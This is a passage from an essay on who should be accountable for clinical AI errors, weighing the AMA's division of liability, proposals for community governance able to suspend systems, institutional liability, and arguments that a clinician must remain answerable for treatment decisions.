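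The American Medical Association (AMA) wants to divide responsibility more explicitly, and its new issue brief assigns distinct responsibilities to physicians, developers and healthcare organisations (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The AMA represents doctors, who would benefit from sharing the liability, and its brief does not change the law. Still, hospitals choose the software and set the workload, and developers decide how the software works, so both can prevent errors that the doctor cannot.

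### Three alternatives to relying on one reviewer

Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues make a broader argument in *Who's really in the loop?*, a June 2026 viewpoint in *The Lancet* (abstract reproduced in Pakenham-Walsh, 2026). They object that AI can spread existing inequities on a large scale, that one supposedly neutral reviewer may miss harm to people disadvantaged in several ways at once, and that clinicians' working conditions prevent them from questioning outputs properly. They propose three alternatives.

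Under the first, the AI provides one opinion among several in a clinical discussion. This could suit a weekly cancer meeting, where a surgeon, a radiologist and an oncologist already debate difficult cases. It is less practical in a ten-minute consultation. Abulibdeh and colleagues note that clinicians in many low- and middle-income countries have huge patient loads and little time, which hinders discussion as much as review. Discussion also doesn't guarantee a more accurate answer. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the physicians who compared analyses with GPT-4 did not outscore it.

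The second alternative is community-owned governance with the authority to suspend harmful systems. In *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, Liu and Liu (2026) describe how a similar power might work. Their example is software that decides which referrals are urgent. The software may apply the hospital's definition of urgency accurately, but that definition also determines who waits longer. Liu and Liu call this an "unclaimed decision" if nobody takes responsibility for justifying it to the public.

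They would let patients and staff influence such choices before the hospital fixes them. For low-impact uses that patients can easily avoid, their input could be advisory. For high-impact or unavoidable uses, their representatives could have formal power to demand reconsideration or pause the system. The hospital would remain accountable, and a named body would settle disagreements and publish its reasons. Small organisations could use existing advisory groups.

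A body of this kind could ask why an algorithm uses cost to estimate need, which a clinician reviewing one score might never ask. But it would need audit results for each group of patients to know whether the software treats them fairly. It should also consider what would replace the software, because suspending it could harm patients if the alternative is a slower or less accurate queue. Liu and Liu say that their proposals still need evaluation.

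The third alternative moves liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the AI. This addresses Toro-Tobon and colleagues' complaint most directly. A hospital that pays for errors has a reason to buy better software, audit it and give reviewers enough time. But this depends on somebody detecting the harm, and liability could discourage a hospital from looking for it. Small clinics might not be able to afford the insurance, and so go without tools that would have helped their patients. Legal protection for safety reviews and shared insurance could reduce these problems but would not eliminate them.

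### Keeping a clinician answerable

Patients could still have a doctor who answers to them if liability moved to institutions. In an October 2026 commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman argued that accountability is the clinician's lasting role, even as AI takes over more of diagnosis. They describe this role as "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty", as quoted in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026).

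Parsons and Rodman's argument concerns treatment more than diagnosis. A diagnosis can be right or wrong, but the best treatment also depends on which risks the patient is willing to take. Clinical trials may not have included anyone with the patient's combination of illnesses, or may have measured outcomes that matter little to the patient. A doctor may therefore have good reason to depart from the technically correct answer, and someone has to be accountable for that decision. They also argue that clinicians who will be held accountable, and who expect to see the patient again, weigh the options differently from a system that faces no consequences.

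This is a plausible account of good doctors, but having something to lose can also distort a doctor's decisions. For example, an endocrinologist might order a needless biopsy to avoid a lawsuit. A doctor's stake in the outcome helps the patient only if their interests match, which depends partly on liability law.

Many patients seem to want a doctor involved. In a survey about AI in endoscopy, 92.3% of patients wanted an endoscopist to oversee it. But a patient can want a doctor to be in charge of an examination without wanting the doctor to confirm every mark on the screen. Liu and Liu cite a 2023 survey in which 62.7% of US adults said it was "very true" that it is important to be notified when AI is used in their care. They also cite two UK citizens' juries, each with 18 members, that preferred accuracy to explainability in the healthcare scenarios they considered. If human review makes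 the results worse, promising it could mislead patients who value accuracy.

Professional bodies disagree about what doctors should have to do. The US Federation of State Medical Boards holds the physician ultimately responsible for using AI. *Recommendations for Clinicians, Technologists, and Healthcare Organizations* (Crowe, Shah and colleagues, 2024), a position statement from the Society of General Internal Medicine, rejects the assumption that physicians will become "AI supervisors" who reliably catch errors. It compares clinical AI to an airline pilot's GPS, whose accuracy the pilot should not have to question when making a flight plan. The society asks developers to build tools that deserve this trust and make verification easy, and healthcare organisations to monitor how the tools perform.

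Rodman signed that statement as well as the later commentary. The two positions are compatible if a doctor can answer for a decision without checking everything that went into it. Doctors already do this when they prescribe potassium tablets based on a laboratory's blood test, which they don't repeat. The laboratory is responsible for calibrating its machines, and the doctor for choosing a treatment that suits the patient and for questioning a result that doesn't fit. Hospitals could divide responsibility for AI in the same way if they audited it as carefully as laboratories check their machines, but many apparently don't.

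*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* proposes matching oversight to risk. Staff might audit administrative tasks afterwards, while diagnoses and treatments would need stronger checks beforehand. These checks may still be ineffective, so before a hospital relies on prior review for its most dangerous tasks, it should measure how often reviewers catch the AI's errors and how often they override it when it is right.

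The comparison with blood tests works less well when the AI's output is the decision. If software clears a prostate scan or renews a prescription on its own, no doctor has considered that patient's case. Parsons and Rodman hold that a clinician truly owns a decision only when they still reason about it, so a doctor who is only named as responsible for the service would not meet their standard.

A hospital could still appoint a doctor to run the service, with the authority to suspend it and the duty to explain its mistakes to patients. That doctor would answer for the decision to let the software decide, based on its audits and outcomes, and patients could ask for a doctor to reconsider their case. This is a weaker form of answerability than Parsons and Rodman want, but it gives patients more than the signature of a clinician who approved the output in a few seconds and had no realistic chance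 of finding an error.
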